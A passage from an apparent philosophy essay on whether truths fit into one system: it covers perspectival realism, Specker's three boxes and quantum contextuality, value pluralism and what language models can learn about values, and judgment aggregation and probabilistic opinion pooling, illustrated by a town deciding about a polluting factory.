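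Perspectival realists think we need not choose. Ronald Giere, in *Scientific Perspectivism* (2006), compared theories and instruments to colour vision. People with ordinary sight and people with red-green colour blindness see the same surface differently, and neither sees a colour that exists independently of the viewer. Similarly, Giere held, scientists can claim only that the world is roughly a certain way according to a given theory or instrument. Michela Massimi, in *Perspectival Realism* (2022), regards the nuclear models as tools that different groups of physicists used to work out what is possible for a nucleus, not as competing descriptions of it. Her view is a form of realism because people who work from one perspective can still judge how well another group's claims hold up.

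In *One Phenomenon, Many Models* (2011), Margaret Morrison argued that the more than thirty models of the nucleus make assumptions that conflict too much for the models to count as complementary views of one thing. She took the inconsistency as a sign that physicists didn't yet understand the nucleus, and thought that calling the models perspectives would not help them understand it.

A monist, who believes that one account could cover everything, will say that both models are partial and idealised. Physicists can explain why the particles move so freely in a crowded nucleus. Two protons can't occupy the same state, nor can two neutrons. Most collisions would have to push a particle into a state that another already fills, so those collisions don't happen. In the 1950s Aage Bohr and Ben Mottelson combined the two pictures in a model where particles orbit inside a nucleus whose overall shape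 can change. In 2022 Baishan Hu, Weiguang Jiang and colleagues calculated properties of this lead nucleus from approximate forces between its particles.

The monist seems to have the stronger argument here. Physicists still need the simple models to understand what a large calculation produces, but that is a fact about physicists and doesn't show that the nucleus has no single account. Longino's case is harder to answer this way, because researchers who study aggression have no agreed underlying theory from which both approaches might follow.

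### Specker's three boxes

Even perspectives that agree about everything they share may not fit into one account. *Specker's Parable of the Over-protective Seer* (Liang, Spekkens and Wiseman, 2010) retells a story that the mathematician Ernst Specker published in 1960. A seer who doesn't want his daughter to marry makes each suitor predict which of three closed boxes contain a gem. Each box either holds a gem or is empty, so his prediction is the same for at least two of them. The seer makes him open two such boxes, and every time one holds a gem and the other is empty.

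Now suppose three observers watch many rounds. One always sees boxes 1 and 2, another sees boxes 2 and 3, and the last sees boxes 1 and 3. Each reports that one of their two boxes is always full and the other empty, and that each box is full half the time. Any two observers agree, because they share only one box and both say it is full half the time. But all three reports can't describe the same three boxes. If box 1 is full and box 2 is empty, box 3 must match one of them.

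We can express the conflict in probabilities. Three boxes can be full or empty in eight ways. In two of these all the boxes match, so no pair differs, and in each of the other six exactly two pairs differ. Whatever mixture of arrangements the seer uses, then,

P(1 differs from 2) + P(2 differs from 3) + P(1 differs from 3) ≤ 2.

The observers report a chance of 1 for each pair, which makes 3.

*Contextuality* (Abramsky, 2020) gives the general rule that if N claims can't all be true together, their probabilities add up to at most N − 1, because at least one claim is false on every occasion. It describes data like the observers' reports as locally consistent but globally inconsistent, and compares them to a drawing of an impossible triangle, where each corner could be built but the whole triangle could not.

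*Contextuality, Cohomology and Paradox* (2015) finds the same pattern without gems or magic, in databases whose separate tables may not come from any one master table, and in circles of statements about one another. Suppose a foreman claims only that the clerk's claim is false, the clerk claims only that the driver's is false, and the driver claims only that the foreman's is false. Any two of these claims can be settled by making one true and the other false, but no assignment of true and false works for all three.

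### When joining always works

There would have been no problem if only two observers had reported, such as the one who sees boxes 1 and 2 and the one who sees boxes 2 and 3. We can fill the first two boxes as the first observer reports, then fill box 3 according to how the second observer says it relates to box 2. The three boxes are then full, empty, full half the time and empty, full, empty the other half. Boxes 1 and 3 always match, which contradicts nothing until a third observer looks at them together.

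In the early 1960s the mathematician N. N. Vorob'ev proved that probability reports which agree wherever they overlap always fit into one joint account if and only if the pattern of overlaps is acyclic. Acyclic roughly means that the pattern contains no unfilled rings. *Consistency, Acyclicity, and Positive Semirings* (2020) and Barbosa's *On monogamy of non-locality and macroscopic averages* (2014) both rely on this theorem.

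Database theorists have a simple test for whether a pattern like this is acyclic. They list what each observer sees, then keep crossing out any item that only one observer sees and any observer whose remaining items all appear on someone else's list. If this removes everything, the pattern is acyclic. With two observers, box 1 goes first because only one of them sees it. That observer is left with only box 2, which the other also sees, so we can cross that observer out. Only one observer now remains, so the rest of the boxes go too. With all three observers, we can't cross anything out, because each box is seen by two observers and no observer's list is contained in another's.

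The smallest ring has three boxes, but giving each observer a wider view doesn't necessarily help. *Possibilistic collapse and extremality of simplicial distributions* (2026) describes the case in which each observer sees all the items except one. Even then, some sets of reports agree wherever they overlap but can't be combined into a single account. Someone has to see all the items together to rule this out.

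Under the theorem, a ring in the pattern of overlaps makes it possible, but not certain, that reports agree wherever they overlap and still don't fit together, so people have to check them. Without a ring, reports that agree on their overlaps always fit into a joint account, though that account may be false because every report may share the same error. For example, if a town collects overlapping testimony in a chain from the angler to the former employee to the plumber, and the overlaps agree, then all the testimony fits together. If a fourth witness connects the two ends of the chain, the testimony might not fit together even when all the overlaps agree.

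### What quantum theory adds

If the boxes stood in a town hall, people would look for a trick, such as a mechanism under the table that moved the gems. Quantum theory makes the problem serious because it predicts similar reports where, as far as anyone can tell, there is no trick. It doesn't allow Specker's own boxes, at least for standard measurements. Liang and colleagues explain that if physicists can make every pair of such measurements in a group together, they can make them all together, so someone could always open the third box.

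For larger rings, *Necessary and sufficient condition for contextuality from incompatibility* (2018) gives a useful version of Vorob'ev's theorem. Each measurement can be drawn as a dot, with a line between any two that physicists can make together. If every ring of four or more dots also has a line between two dots that aren't neighbours in the ring, a joint account always exists. The smallest ring in quantum theory that can lack a joint account therefore has four measurements.

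Abramsky works through one. A source sends one particle to Alice and another to Bob, who are far apart. Alice chooses between measurements a1 and a2, Bob chooses between b1 and b2, and every result is 0 or 1. Nobody can make a1 and a2 on the same particle at once, or b1 and b2. Consider four claims about the results:

a1 = b1, a1 = b2, a2 = b1, a2 ≠ b2.

The first three statements imply that a2 equals b2, which contradicts the fourth, so at most three can be true together and their chances can sum to at most 3. For a suitable pair of particles, quantum theory gives chances of 1, 3/4, 3/4 and 3/4, which sum to 3.25. Neither Alice's nor Bob's own statistics depend on what the other chooses, so the reports agree wherever they overlap. Experimenters have confirmed violations of limits like this many times, including in tests by several teams in 2015 that closed the main loopholes.

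If the source doesn't influence which measurements Alice and Bob choose, then no list of results fixed in advance, independently of those choices, can explain what they see. Abramsky concludes that the quantities have no objective values apart from the context in which someone measures them. This result is much stronger than anything the nuclear models provided, because no further detail about the particles could supply such a list. But it rules out only complete accounts in which every quantity has a value of its own. Physicists calculate all four chances from a single description, the quantum state of the pair.

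*Necessity of Combining Mutually Incompatible Perspectives* (Aerts, Aerts and Schroeck) uses two hyperbolas, one rotated 45 degrees from the other, to show how a single description can cover things that no single perspective makes simple. Each curve has a simple equation with axes chosen to suit it, and no choice of axes makes both equations simple, but one longer equation describes both curves. Similarly, no single frame suits both a particle's position and its momentum, but one quantum state gives the probabilities of the results of measuring either.

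These results give a town's residents little reason to worry that reports about their river can't be combined into one account. Barbosa shows that when each experimenter measures only the average behaviour of a large enough group of particles, the averages always fit into one joint account. The group needs only as many particles as there are measurements to choose from, and a glass of water has vastly more. If careful reports about lead levels agree where they overlap but don't fit together, the likely causes are ordinary. Perhaps the witnesses looked on different days, or the factory behaved differently depending on who was watching.

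### Adding "according to"

Writing "according to perspective A" before each claim easily removes every contradiction discussed so far. For example, the sun moves according to one frame of reference and stands still according to another. Nucleons collide often according to the liquid drop model and move almost independently according to the shell model. Is an account written this way single, complete and consistent?

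Labelling each claim with the context in which it is checked is certainly consistent. For Specker's boxes, we replace "box 1 is full" with two claims, "box 1 is full when opened with box 2" and "box 1 is full when opened with box 3", and do the same for the other boxes. This gives six quantities, each belonging to only one pair. The pairs no longer overlap, so Vorob'ev's condition holds and a joint account exists. A coin toss can decide which box in each pair is full. Each pair then has exactly one full box with probability 1, and the three probabilities sum to 3 without contradiction. Liang and colleagues imagine a clever suitor who explains the boxes in much this way, by supposing that they have no fixed contents and that opening a pair produces one gem at random.

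The labels let us keep every report without contradiction, but the reports are no longer integrated. Before we added the labels, a person who knew that box 1 differed from box 2, and box 2 from box 3, could infer something about boxes 1 and 3. Now they can't, because "box 2 when opened with box 1" and "box 2 when opened with box 3" are different quantities. We have lost the connections that let people fill gaps and catch lies in a web of truth.

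Labels do less damage when there is a rule for getting from one perspective to another. "The sun moves according to an observer on earth" loses nothing, since anyone can calculate from it what an observer elsewhere would see. The quantum state also provides such a rule. Physicists can work out the state by measuring many particles prepared in the same way, some in one context and some in another, and then predict the results in contexts they have never tried. So both cases can belong to an integrated account, although the quantum state doesn't specify what is in the boxes. Where nobody has such a rule, as with the two approaches to aggression, the labelled claims are more like a collection than an integrated account.

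If a perspectivist says it is simply true that the river is safe according to the angler, then some truths need no label. If that is true only according to some further perspective, then the claim needs a second label, the resulting claim needs a third, and so on. Aerts and colleagues pose a similar dilemma about the idea that truth is relative to a context. Accepting that some truths need no label seems much better, and it allows a monist to say that there is one account of who sees what from where. Grim's argument would still apply to that account, because a set of labelled truths, like any other set, has more subsets than members.

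Someone who attributes every claim to its source can no longer find mistakes. "According to the newspaper, the lead in the water is within the limit" is true even if the newspaper misplaced a decimal point. If two laboratories report different lead levels, a town can record each figure under the laboratory's name without contradiction, but it still won't know whether the water exceeds the limit.

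## Whether truths about values fit together

When two laboratories disagree about how much lead is in a river, a third can help show which is right, but no laboratory can settle whether a factory on that river ought to close. Some philosophers think better instruments wouldn't solve this problem, because truths about what is good or right don't form one system. On their view, a person who knows some of these truths can't work out the rest.

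### Value pluralism

In an address that The New York Review of Books published in 1988, the philosopher Isaiah Berlin described an ideal he had found in thinkers from Plato onwards: every real question has one true answer, there is a dependable way to find it, and all the true answers fit together into a single whole. Berlin began to doubt that this held for morals when he read Machiavelli, who thought that a state like the Roman republic needed proud and forceful citizens, and that ruthless people would trample anyone who lived by Christian humility. Machiavelli thought nobody could combine the Roman virtues with the Christian ones, though he did not condemn the Christian ones.

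Queloz divides value pluralism into four claims. One is that there are several values, none of which can be reduced to another. Utilitarians usually deny this because they measure everything by some form of utility, such as how far people get what they prefer.

Pluralists also claim that some values are incompatible. Berlin's example is that complete liberty for wolves means death for lambs. Bernard Williams (1981), in *Conflicts of values*, credited him with seeing that nobody could remove all such conflicts without losing something valuable. The conflicts can arise within one person, so they don't depend on groups wanting different things. Thomas Nagel (2001), in *Pluralism and Coherence*, distinguished incompatibility from a sharper conflict that he called opposition. Nobody can live both in the country and in the city, but a farmer need not think badly of city life. By contrast, someone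 who fully accepts Christian humility has to regard Roman pride as a vice.

In *Pluralism and Liberalism*, Berlin and Williams (1994) distinguish a narrow and a wide sense of the claim that values are incommensurable. In the narrow sense, there is no common unit for adding up what we gain and lose when we trade one value for another. In the wide sense, no other general procedure, such as a rule that health always comes before wages, settles the conflicts either. The political theorist George Crowder regards the denial that one correct formula resolves every conflict as the core of Berlin's pluralism, because a monist can admit that values conflict and still believe in such a formula.

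Finally, pluralists see no reason to expect truths about values to form a system. Nagel argues that scientific beliefs have to fit together because they describe a single world, while beliefs about value are not part of an attempt to describe one. Queloz adds that our values came from many traditions that mixed over time, so it would be surprising if they were orderly. This historical argument seems weaker, because our beliefs about nature also have a disorderly history, and nature may still be orderly. A messy history explains why people's beliefs about value don't fit together, but it is little evidence about whether the truths do, unless those truths are simply products of the traditions.

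Berlin believed in objective values. He distinguished his view from relativism, which he compared to one person preferring coffee and another champagne, with nothing more to discuss. Pluralists of his kind therefore think that someone who sees no value in the workers' livelihoods is missing something real.

### Two forms of conflict

Closing the factory would keep lead away from the children who swim in the river, but it would also take wages from the families who depend on the plant. So the town is both required to close it for the sake of health and forbidden to close it for the sake of livelihoods.

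Two acts can also conflict. Suppose the town ought to replace the lead pipes in its old houses and ought to support workers who lose their jobs, but can afford only one of these. A grant would remove this conflict. But no grant could give the owners complete freedom to run the plant and also give the residents complete protection from it, because more of one means less of the other.

It may look as if anyone who accepts both sides of such a conflict contradicts themselves. But "the town ought not to close the factory" is different from "it is not the case that the town ought to close the factory", and only the second directly denies that it ought to. To get a contradiction, we need some further principles:

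1. The town ought to replace the pipes.
2. The town ought to support the workers.
3. So the town ought to do both.
4. Whatever the town ought to do, it can do.
5. So the town can do both.

The last line is false, so we have to give something up. Logicians call the step from the first two lines to the third agglomeration, and Williams rejected it in his 1965 essay *Ethical consistency*. Beirlaen (2011), in *Ethical Consistency and the Logic of Ought*, agrees that moral conflicts are real but thinks rejecting every use of agglomeration is too crude. If a town ought to test its water and ought to publish the results, we normally conclude that it ought to do both. Beirlaen proposes a more refined rule instead.

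Queloz describes truths about values as both inconsistent and disconnected. If Williams is right, they may be consistent but poorly integrated. Someone could then list them all without contradiction and know each thing the town ought to do, but still be unable to infer what it ought to do overall.

### Conflict without error

If a resident notices that she believes both that the lead exceeds the limit and that it doesn't, she knows that one of these beliefs is false and should trust both less until she finds the mistake. If she notices that health is a reason to close the factory and that livelihoods are a reason to keep it open, she may have made no mistake, and she can remain as confident of each as before. She still needs to judge which matters more in this case.

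After she has made that judgment, the value she decided against still matters to her. Queloz, following Williams, points out that we often regret giving up such a value, and that a town that closed its factory might owe the workers an apology or compensation. When we give up a belief about lead because it turned out to be false, we don't feel that we owe anything.

Fives (2024) objects that Williams needs a further step to explain why anyone should regret not acting on a defeated reason. The objection is fair because people can explain regret in other ways. A utilitarian who closes the factory can regret the lost wages because they are a real cost, while thinking that the town did its only duty. So regret is evidence that something valuable was lost, but it doesn't show that the values had no common measure.

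Contradictions in testimony can help a learner catch a lying witness, but a learner who treats every conflict between values as an error will throw away truths. Queloz makes this criticism of a 2024 method that draws moral and social requirements from a language model and filters them for consistency. In the town, such a filter might keep the case for closing the factory and delete the workers' case against it.

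But some conflicts between moral judgments do indicate an error. If a resident says that one factory ought to close and that another just like it ought to stay open, she should either find a relevant difference or change her mind. She may favor the second factory only because her cousin works there. A learner could use such conflicts to correct itself, but it would need a way to distinguish them from conflicts in which both sides are right.

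### The case for a single system

Utilitarians think health and wages matter for the same reason, which is that they affect how well people's lives go. Suppose closing the factory would prevent 900 units of harm and cause 700. Then the factory ought to close, and there is no second truth that it ought to stay open, because the sum already includes the workers' losses. The psychologist Joshua Greene finds utilitarianism attractive for AI partly because it offers a unified way to weigh values, and he thinks people must make their values consistent before they put them into machines.

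Ordinary practice gives utilitarians some support. A regulator who sets a limit for lead above zero accepts some harm to health for lower costs. A pluralist can answer that her decision shows only which consideration she put first, not that she measured both in one unit. This answer is harder to defend if she makes a thousand such decisions consistently, because anyone could then calculate how much health she gives up for a given saving. The pluralist would have to add that this rate only summarises her judgments, and that an equally reasonable regulator might have reached a different one. Berlin himself suspected that utilitarian solutions did good more often than they went wrong.

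Kantians accept that there are many duties but deny that they ever truly conflict. They say that if the town can't both replace the pipes and support the workers, it can't have a duty to do both, so one of them only seemed to be a duty. Kant allowed that the grounds for duties can conflict, in which case the stronger ground determines the duty. This explains why hard choices feel like conflicts, and it preserves both agglomeration and the principle that we can do whatever we ought to do. But the town still has to find out which ground is stronger. Without a rule for this, nobody can infer a new duty from those already known, even though the duties are consistent.

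Ronald Dworkin tried to interpret liberty and equality so that they fit together. One might say, for instance, that liberty never included a right to poison the neighbours, so closing the factory takes no liberty from its owners. Berlin thought that harmonising values like this changes what the words mean. That objection seems too sweeping, because people sometimes discover that they had misunderstood a value, and few would regret losing the freedom to poison a river. Reinterpretation helps less with the workers, who lose their wages however we define a livelihood.

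Moral realists hold that moral claims are true or false independently of what anyone thinks of them. Some, such as David Brink, argue that much moral disagreement comes from disagreement about nonmoral facts, so it should shrink as people learn more. This is often right. Residents who oppose closure because they blame the old pipes might change their minds after a test at the outfall, and a cheap filter could remove the need to choose between health and wages. An even split over closure is therefore poor evidence that values conflict.

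Pluralism could still be true. Nagel calls Berlin a realist, and informed people might come to agree that either choice would sacrifice something important. Information can also reveal a conflict. A town has no reason to consider closing its largest employer until it discovers the lead.

### Comparing without a common measure

Crowder once argued that if values have no common measure, reason can't determine how we choose between them. Berlin and Williams replied that he had confused two claims. They thought it obvious that reason doesn't require one value to take priority in every case, but obviously false that reason can't help us choose in any particular case. Justice may matter more than loyalty in one situation and less in another, and sensible people can discuss which situation they are in. A fixed rule would not make them more rational, because people who disagree about the cases will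 probably disagree about the rule too. Riley (2005), in *Interpreting Berlin's Liberalism*, nevertheless thinks critics have good reason to read Berlin's pluralism as denying that such choices can be rational.

The philosopher Ruth Chang points out that we can compare things without a common unit of measurement. We can tell that lead poisoning in forty children is worse than the loss of one afternoon's wages without converting childhood illness into money.

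Closer cases are harder. Suppose the town can either close the factory and pay the workers a pension or keep it open under strict controls, and judges that neither option is better. Someone then adds one day's pay to the pension. If the options had been exactly equal, this would make closure better. So if the town still judges that neither is better, the options weren't equal.

Chang thinks that such options are "on a par", meaning that neither is better and they are not equal, but they are in the same neighbourhood of value. The example doesn't prove that she is right. The options might be impossible to compare, "better" might be too vague to apply, or one option might be better without anyone knowing it. If she is right, though, all the relevant information can still leave a choice unsettled. Chang holds that a person can then create a reason by committing to one option. Queloz prefers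 to say that the person discovers what matters most to them. On either view, somebody else with the same information might reasonably choose differently.

### What a language model could learn

Queloz concludes that Amodei's optimism about the web of truth doesn't extend to values. If pluralists are right, a language model can't use connections between truths about values to fill gaps or catch mistakes, so values should be harder for it to model comprehensively than geography.

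This is an argument that truths about values are hard to learn, and it assumes that there are such truths. Facts can be learned even if they aren't connected. The birthdays of a town's residents don't imply one another, so no one can work out a missing birthday from the rest, but anyone with a complete register can learn them all.

Queloz accepts that models can learn which values conflict. He discusses Kaleido, a model that Taylor Sorensen and colleagues trained on about 218,000 examples of values, rights and duties in 31,000 situations. Given a lie that protects a friend's feelings, Kaleido can list honesty and the friend's well-being, estimate whether each supports or opposes the lie, and score how relevant each is. But its training examples came from another language model, GPT-4, so the relevance score is closer to the chance that GPT-4 would mention a value than to a judgment of that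 value's importance.

Queloz also cites a 2025 study in which people rated GPT-4o's advice as more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than that of the New York Times's ethics column. The Cosmos Institute's *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* argues that models must be very capable at some kinds of moral reasoning, because they decide well which requests from millions of users to answer. However, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers on the ethical competence of language models and found that the papers focused mainly on whether models match human judgments about carefully chosen cases. A model could do well on such tests by learning what people tend to say. To test Queloz's claim, researchers would need moral problems unlike anything in the training data and some way to decide which answers were correct.

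Whether there is a single body of truths to learn depends on which claims we mean. If Berlin is right, it is true for everyone that health is a reason to close the factory and that livelihoods are a reason to keep it open, so both claims can belong to one body of truths. Williams's own theory makes even this less certain, because he thought that a person's reasons depend on what that person already wants or values. *Williams on ethics knowledge and reflection* notes that this view seems to threaten hopes for objectivity in ethics. It may also be true that health outweighs livelihoods in this town, but if there is no general formula for weighing them, a learner would have to judge the case on its own. And if closing the factory and keeping it open are on a par, there is no truth about which is better, so a model could not learn one from any amount of data.

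Queloz also argues that only the person who has to act can finally decide what matters most to them. Muriel Leuenberger (2025), in *Against Personalized AI Moral Advisors*, concluded that this counts against AI advisors fitted to each user and in favour of general ones, because an advisor that predicts what matters to someone from their past choices could discourage them from asking themselves that again. Queloz (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limitations of AI Moral Advisors*, replied that the lack of system in values limits general advisors too.

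Queloz's main example of a personal decision is a choice between careers in philosophy and consulting, where the person who chooses also lives with most of the results. Closing a factory, however, affects people who opposed it, and residents may disagree about what matters most to their town. Even if each resident reaches a clear answer, they still need a way to turn those answers into one decision.

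## Rules for combining judgments and probabilities

The simplest way to turn many answers into one is to take a majority vote on each claim. Suppose a town may fine its factory only if two claims are true: the lead level in the river exceeds the legal limit, and the factory is the source of the lead. A mother accepts both. A plumber agrees that the level is over the limit but blames the old pipes. An angler agrees that the factory is the source but thinks the level is within the limit.

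| | The lead exceeds the limit | The factory is the source | Both claims are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother | yes | yes | yes |
| Plumber | yes | no | no |
| Angler | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each resident is consistent, but the majority verdicts contradict one another. Most residents accept that the lead level is too high, most accept that the factory is the source, and most deny that both are true.

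### The discursive dilemma

Legal scholars noticed this problem in courts. *The theory of judgment aggregation* (List, 2009) recounts an example from Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager in which three judges must decide whether a defendant broke a contract. He is liable only if the contract forbade a certain act and he did it. The judges divide as the residents do, so he wins if they vote on liability but loses if they vote on the two conditions.

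List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, show that this problem, which they call the discursive dilemma, also arises outside law. In one example, three employees consider giving up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. They agree to do so if the danger is serious, the guard works and the loss is bearable. Each employee doubts a different condition, so two out of three accept each condition, but all three oppose the sacrifice. The problem can also arise across votes held months apart. A political party might promise in January to lower taxes and in June to spend more on defence, then find in September that these promises commit it to cuts elsewhere that its members reject.

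Majority voting can go wrong in this way whenever three or more of the claims and their denials can't all be true together, although any smaller selection of them can. Specker's boxes had the same structure, since any two of the observers' reports were consistent but all three were not. Two claims that contradict each other can't cause the problem, because if each had a majority, at least one person would have accepted both and so been inconsistent.

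### List and Pettit's theorem

A cleverer rule might seem able to avoid the contradiction. List and Pettit proved that no rule can satisfy all of the following conditions when two or more people judge two independent claims, the joint claim that both are true, and the denials of these:

1. The rule works for every combination of opinions, as long as each person's own opinions are rational. A rational person accepts every claim or its denial, never accepts both, and accepts whatever follows from the claims they accept. (List and Pettit call this condition universal domain.)
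2. The result stays the same if people swap opinions with one another, so nobody's opinion has special weight (anonymity).
3. The result on each claim depends only on who accepts that claim, and the same standard applies to every claim (systematicity).
4. The collective opinions are rational in the same sense as each person's.

The three residents show why. Two accept that the lead is too high, two accept that the factory is the source, and two deny the joint claim. Under anonymity and systematicity, only the number of supporters matters, so the town must accept all three opinions or none. If it accepts all three, it contradicts itself. If it accepts none, it must accept the joint claim, because it has not accepted the denial. But the joint claim implies that the lead is too high, which the town has not accepted.

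The argument extends to any larger odd number of people if we add them in pairs, with one person in each pair accepting both claims and the other rejecting both. This keeps the three counts equal. With an even number, we can choose opinions so that half the people accept the joint claim and the other half deny it. The town must then accept both the joint claim and its denial, or neither, and either result is irrational.

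The theorem shows that every rule of this kind fails for some combination of opinions, not that contradictions are common. Giving up anonymity doesn't help much. List reports that Marc Pauly and Martin van Hees later proved that, for claims connected like these, only dictatorships satisfy the other conditions. A dictatorship is a rule that always copies the opinions of one particular person.

Systematicity is easier to question because it combines two demands. A town could judge each claim by the votes on that claim alone but use different standards for accepting and denying it, such as accepting a claim only if everyone does and otherwise accepting its denial. This is always consistent for the three claims in the table, because everyone accepts the joint claim exactly when everyone accepts both of its parts. But if thirty-nine residents think the lead is too high and one disagrees, the town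 would have to conclude that the lead is within the limit. List reports that even different standards don't help for some more tightly connected sets of claims, where any rule that judges each claim separately, respects unanimous opinions and always gives a rational result is a dictatorship.

### The price of each way out

Under most practical rules, therefore, the group no longer judges each claim separately. With a premise-based rule, the residents vote only on the two basic claims and deduce the rest. The town then concludes that both are true and fines the factory, although two of the three residents think the conditions for a fine don't hold. In the workplace example, the same rule would lead the employees to make a sacrifice that all of them oppose.

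The rule also gives people a reason to misreport their opinions. The plumber, who thinks the factory shouldn't be fined, can prevent the fine by voting that the lead is within the limit, even though he doesn't believe it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief Merging and Judgment Aggregation* points out that judging each claim separately protects a rule against this kind of manipulation. Someone also has to choose the premises, and List and Pettit see no neutral way to do so, because one person's conclusion may be another's premise.

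A conclusion-based rule lets the residents vote only on the joint claim, which loses by two to one. The result matches what most of them think about the fine but gives no reasons for it. The town can't tell whether to replace its pipes, as the plumber would, or stop worrying about the lead, as the angler would. The rule leaves out most of what the residents know about the river.

A town can also vote on the claims in a fixed order and treat each result as binding on later ones. If the residents vote first on the lead and the source, they get the premise-based answer. If they vote on the lead and then on the joint claim, they accept that the lead is too high but reject the joint claim, so they must conclude that the factory is not the source. If they vote on the source and then on the joint claim, they must conclude that the lead is within the limit. The same opinions can therefore lead to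 three different conclusions about the river, so whoever sets the order can choose among them.

Distance-based rules come from computer science, where researchers use them to merge conflicting databases. Such a rule picks the consistent set of answers that would require people to change the fewest answers in total. In the town, accepting everything would change two of the plumber's answers, two of the angler's and none of the mother's, for a total of four. Adopting the plumber's or the angler's answers would also require four changes, and rejecting everything would require five. The rule therefore produces a three-way tie between the residents' original opinions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the same result for the three judges.

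The tie depends on counting the joint claim as a separate answer. If we count only changes to the two basic claims, accepting both requires two changes, adopting the plumber's or the angler's answers requires three, and rejecting both requires four, so the factory loses outright. Leaving out the joint claim changes the result without changing anyone's beliefs, since each person's answer on it follows from their other answers.

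List and Pettit also consider leaving some questions open. If the town has to decide k claims, it could accept a claim or its denial only when more than (k − 1)/k of the residents do. For three claims the threshold is two thirds. If three opinions each had more support than that, their shares would add up to more than 2, which is possible only if at least one resident holds all three. If every resident is consistent, the three opinions therefore can't contradict one another. But the town may learn very little under this rule. In the table, no opinion has more than two thirds of the vote, so the town would reach no conclusion about the lead, the source or the fine.

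Discussion might remove the problem before anyone votes. List proved that majority votes by an odd number of people are always rational if the people can stand in a single line where, for every claim, all the supporters are on one side and all the opponents are on the other. The majority then agrees with the person in the middle on every claim. The mother, the plumber and the angler can't form such a line, and nothing guarantees that discussion would change their opinions so that they could.

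If a town wants the truth and its residents know different things about the premises, the premises-first rule seems the most sensible of these. But how often it gives a true answer depends on the residents' reliability, which List and Pettit's theorem doesn't cover.

### Linear and geometric pooling

Yes-or-no votes also don't record how sure people are. In *The Discursive Dilemma as a Lottery Paradox*, Douven and Romeijn compare the dilemma to a puzzle about a large lottery, where it seems reasonable to believe of each ticket that it will lose, although one must win. They use the comparison to prove a variation on List and Pettit's theorem that also covers rules that don't judge each claim separately. The lottery is less puzzling in terms of probabilities, because each ticket can have a high chance of losing even though they can't all lose. This suggests that a town might do better to collect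 probabilities.

Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, compare several ways of combining them. Linear pooling takes a weighted average. If P₁(A) is the first person's probability for claim A, and so on, then the pooled probability is

P(A) = w₁P₁(A) + … + wₙPₙ(A),

where the weights w₁ to wₙ are fixed, none is negative, and they add up to 1.

Geometric pooling works with complete possibilities instead of single claims. Two claims give four possibilities, because both may be true, either may be true alone, or neither may be true. For each possibility ω, the pooled probability is

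P(ω) = c × P₁(ω)^w₁ × … × Pₙ(ω)^wₙ,

where c is the number that makes the results add up to 1. For two people with equal weights, we multiply their probabilities for each possibility, take the square root, and rescale.

Suppose a teacher gives a probability of 0.9 to both the claim that the lead exceeds the limit and the claim that the bridge needs repair. She considers the claims independent, meaning that learning whether one is true would not change her opinion of the other, so she gives a probability of 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 to both being true. A baker also considers the claims independent but gives each a probability of only 0.1.

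| | Teacher | Baker | Linear pool | Geometric pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both claims are true | 0.81 | 0.01 | 0.41 | 0.25 |
| Only the lead claim is true | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.25 |
| Only the bridge claim is true | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.25 |
| Neither is true | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.41 | 0.25 |

Both rules give each claim a probability of 0.5. If the claims were still independent, the probability that both are true would be 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, which is the geometric result, but the linear result is 0.41. With the linear pool, an engineer's report that the bridge needs repair would raise the probability that the lead is too high from 0.5 to 0.41/0.5 = 0.82, although the teacher and the baker agree that the bridge has nothing to do with the lead.

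The linear result makes sense for someone who thinks that either the teacher's probabilities or the baker's are right, and that each is equally likely to be. For that person, the engineer's report is evidence that the teacher is the better judge. This is a reasonable way to think about two witnesses, but neither the teacher nor the baker thinks this way about the river.

In *Probabilistic opinion pooling generalized Part two* (2014), Dietrich and List consider pooling opinions on basic claims first and using the results to constrain the rest, much like a premise-based vote. The town could average the two people's probabilities for each claim to get 0.5, treat the claims as independent, as both people do, and reach 0.25 without the geometric rule.

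### What pooling keeps and loses

Linear pooling has two attractive properties. The town's probability for a claim depends only on what people think of that claim, so nobody can change it by adding other questions to the list. And if everyone has the same probabilities, pooling doesn't change them. Dietrich and List report a theorem that linear pooling is the only method with both properties when there are more than two possibilities. They also found that conditions of this kind lead to averaging for probabilities but to dictatorship for yes-or-no judgments, so it helps to collect probabilities instead of yes-or-no judgments.

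But a linear pool must keep each person's weight the same across all claims, so a town can't trust people most on what they know best. Suppose the angler thinks there is a 0.8 probability that the factory is the main source of lead, and the plumber thinks there is a 0.7 probability that the pipes are. If the town relies only on the angler about the factory and only on the plumber about the pipes, the two probabilities add up to 1.5, even though the lead can have only one main source.

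With linear pooling, the result also depends on when evidence arrives. If the engineer reports before the teacher and the baker combine their opinions, neither changes their mind about the lead, and the average stays at 0.5. If the engineer reports afterwards, the pooled probability becomes 0.82. Someone who controlled the report could therefore time it to get the result they preferred. Geometric pooling gives 0.5 either way. Dietrich and List show that, with geometric pooling, it never matters whether people pool before or after learning the evidence, as long as everyone learns the same thing. They call this property external Bayesianity.

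Geometric pooling also preserves unanimous opinions, but it doesn't treat each claim separately, and it gives great influence to anyone who is nearly certain that something is false. If the mother gives a probability of 0.9 that the factory is the source and its manager gives one in a million, the linear pool is 0.45 and the geometric pool is about 0.003. Geometric pooling doesn't always preserve independence, either. If the teacher and the baker also disagreed about further details, such as which compound of lead was in the water, the pool could connect two claims that both of them considered unrelated. Dietrich and List note that linear pooling has the same fault unless it copies one person. They doubt that a rule should always preserve independence, because some independence is accidental and doesn't reflect insight into causes.

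Even keeping unanimous opinions can be a mistake. Suppose two residents each give 0.9 to the lead being too high. If both rely on the same laboratory report, the town should probably believe 0.9 too. But if each started at 0.5 and then ran a separate test, the two tests together support a higher figure:

(0.9 × 0.9) / (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1) ≈ 0.99.

Dietrich and List recommend this kind of multiplicative pooling when people have different private evidence, and geometric pooling when they share their evidence but interpret it differently. The two residents report the same numbers in both cases, so no rule that uses only their probabilities can give the right answer every time. Someone also has to find out whether the evidence behind those probabilities was private or shared.

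### When people exchange opinions

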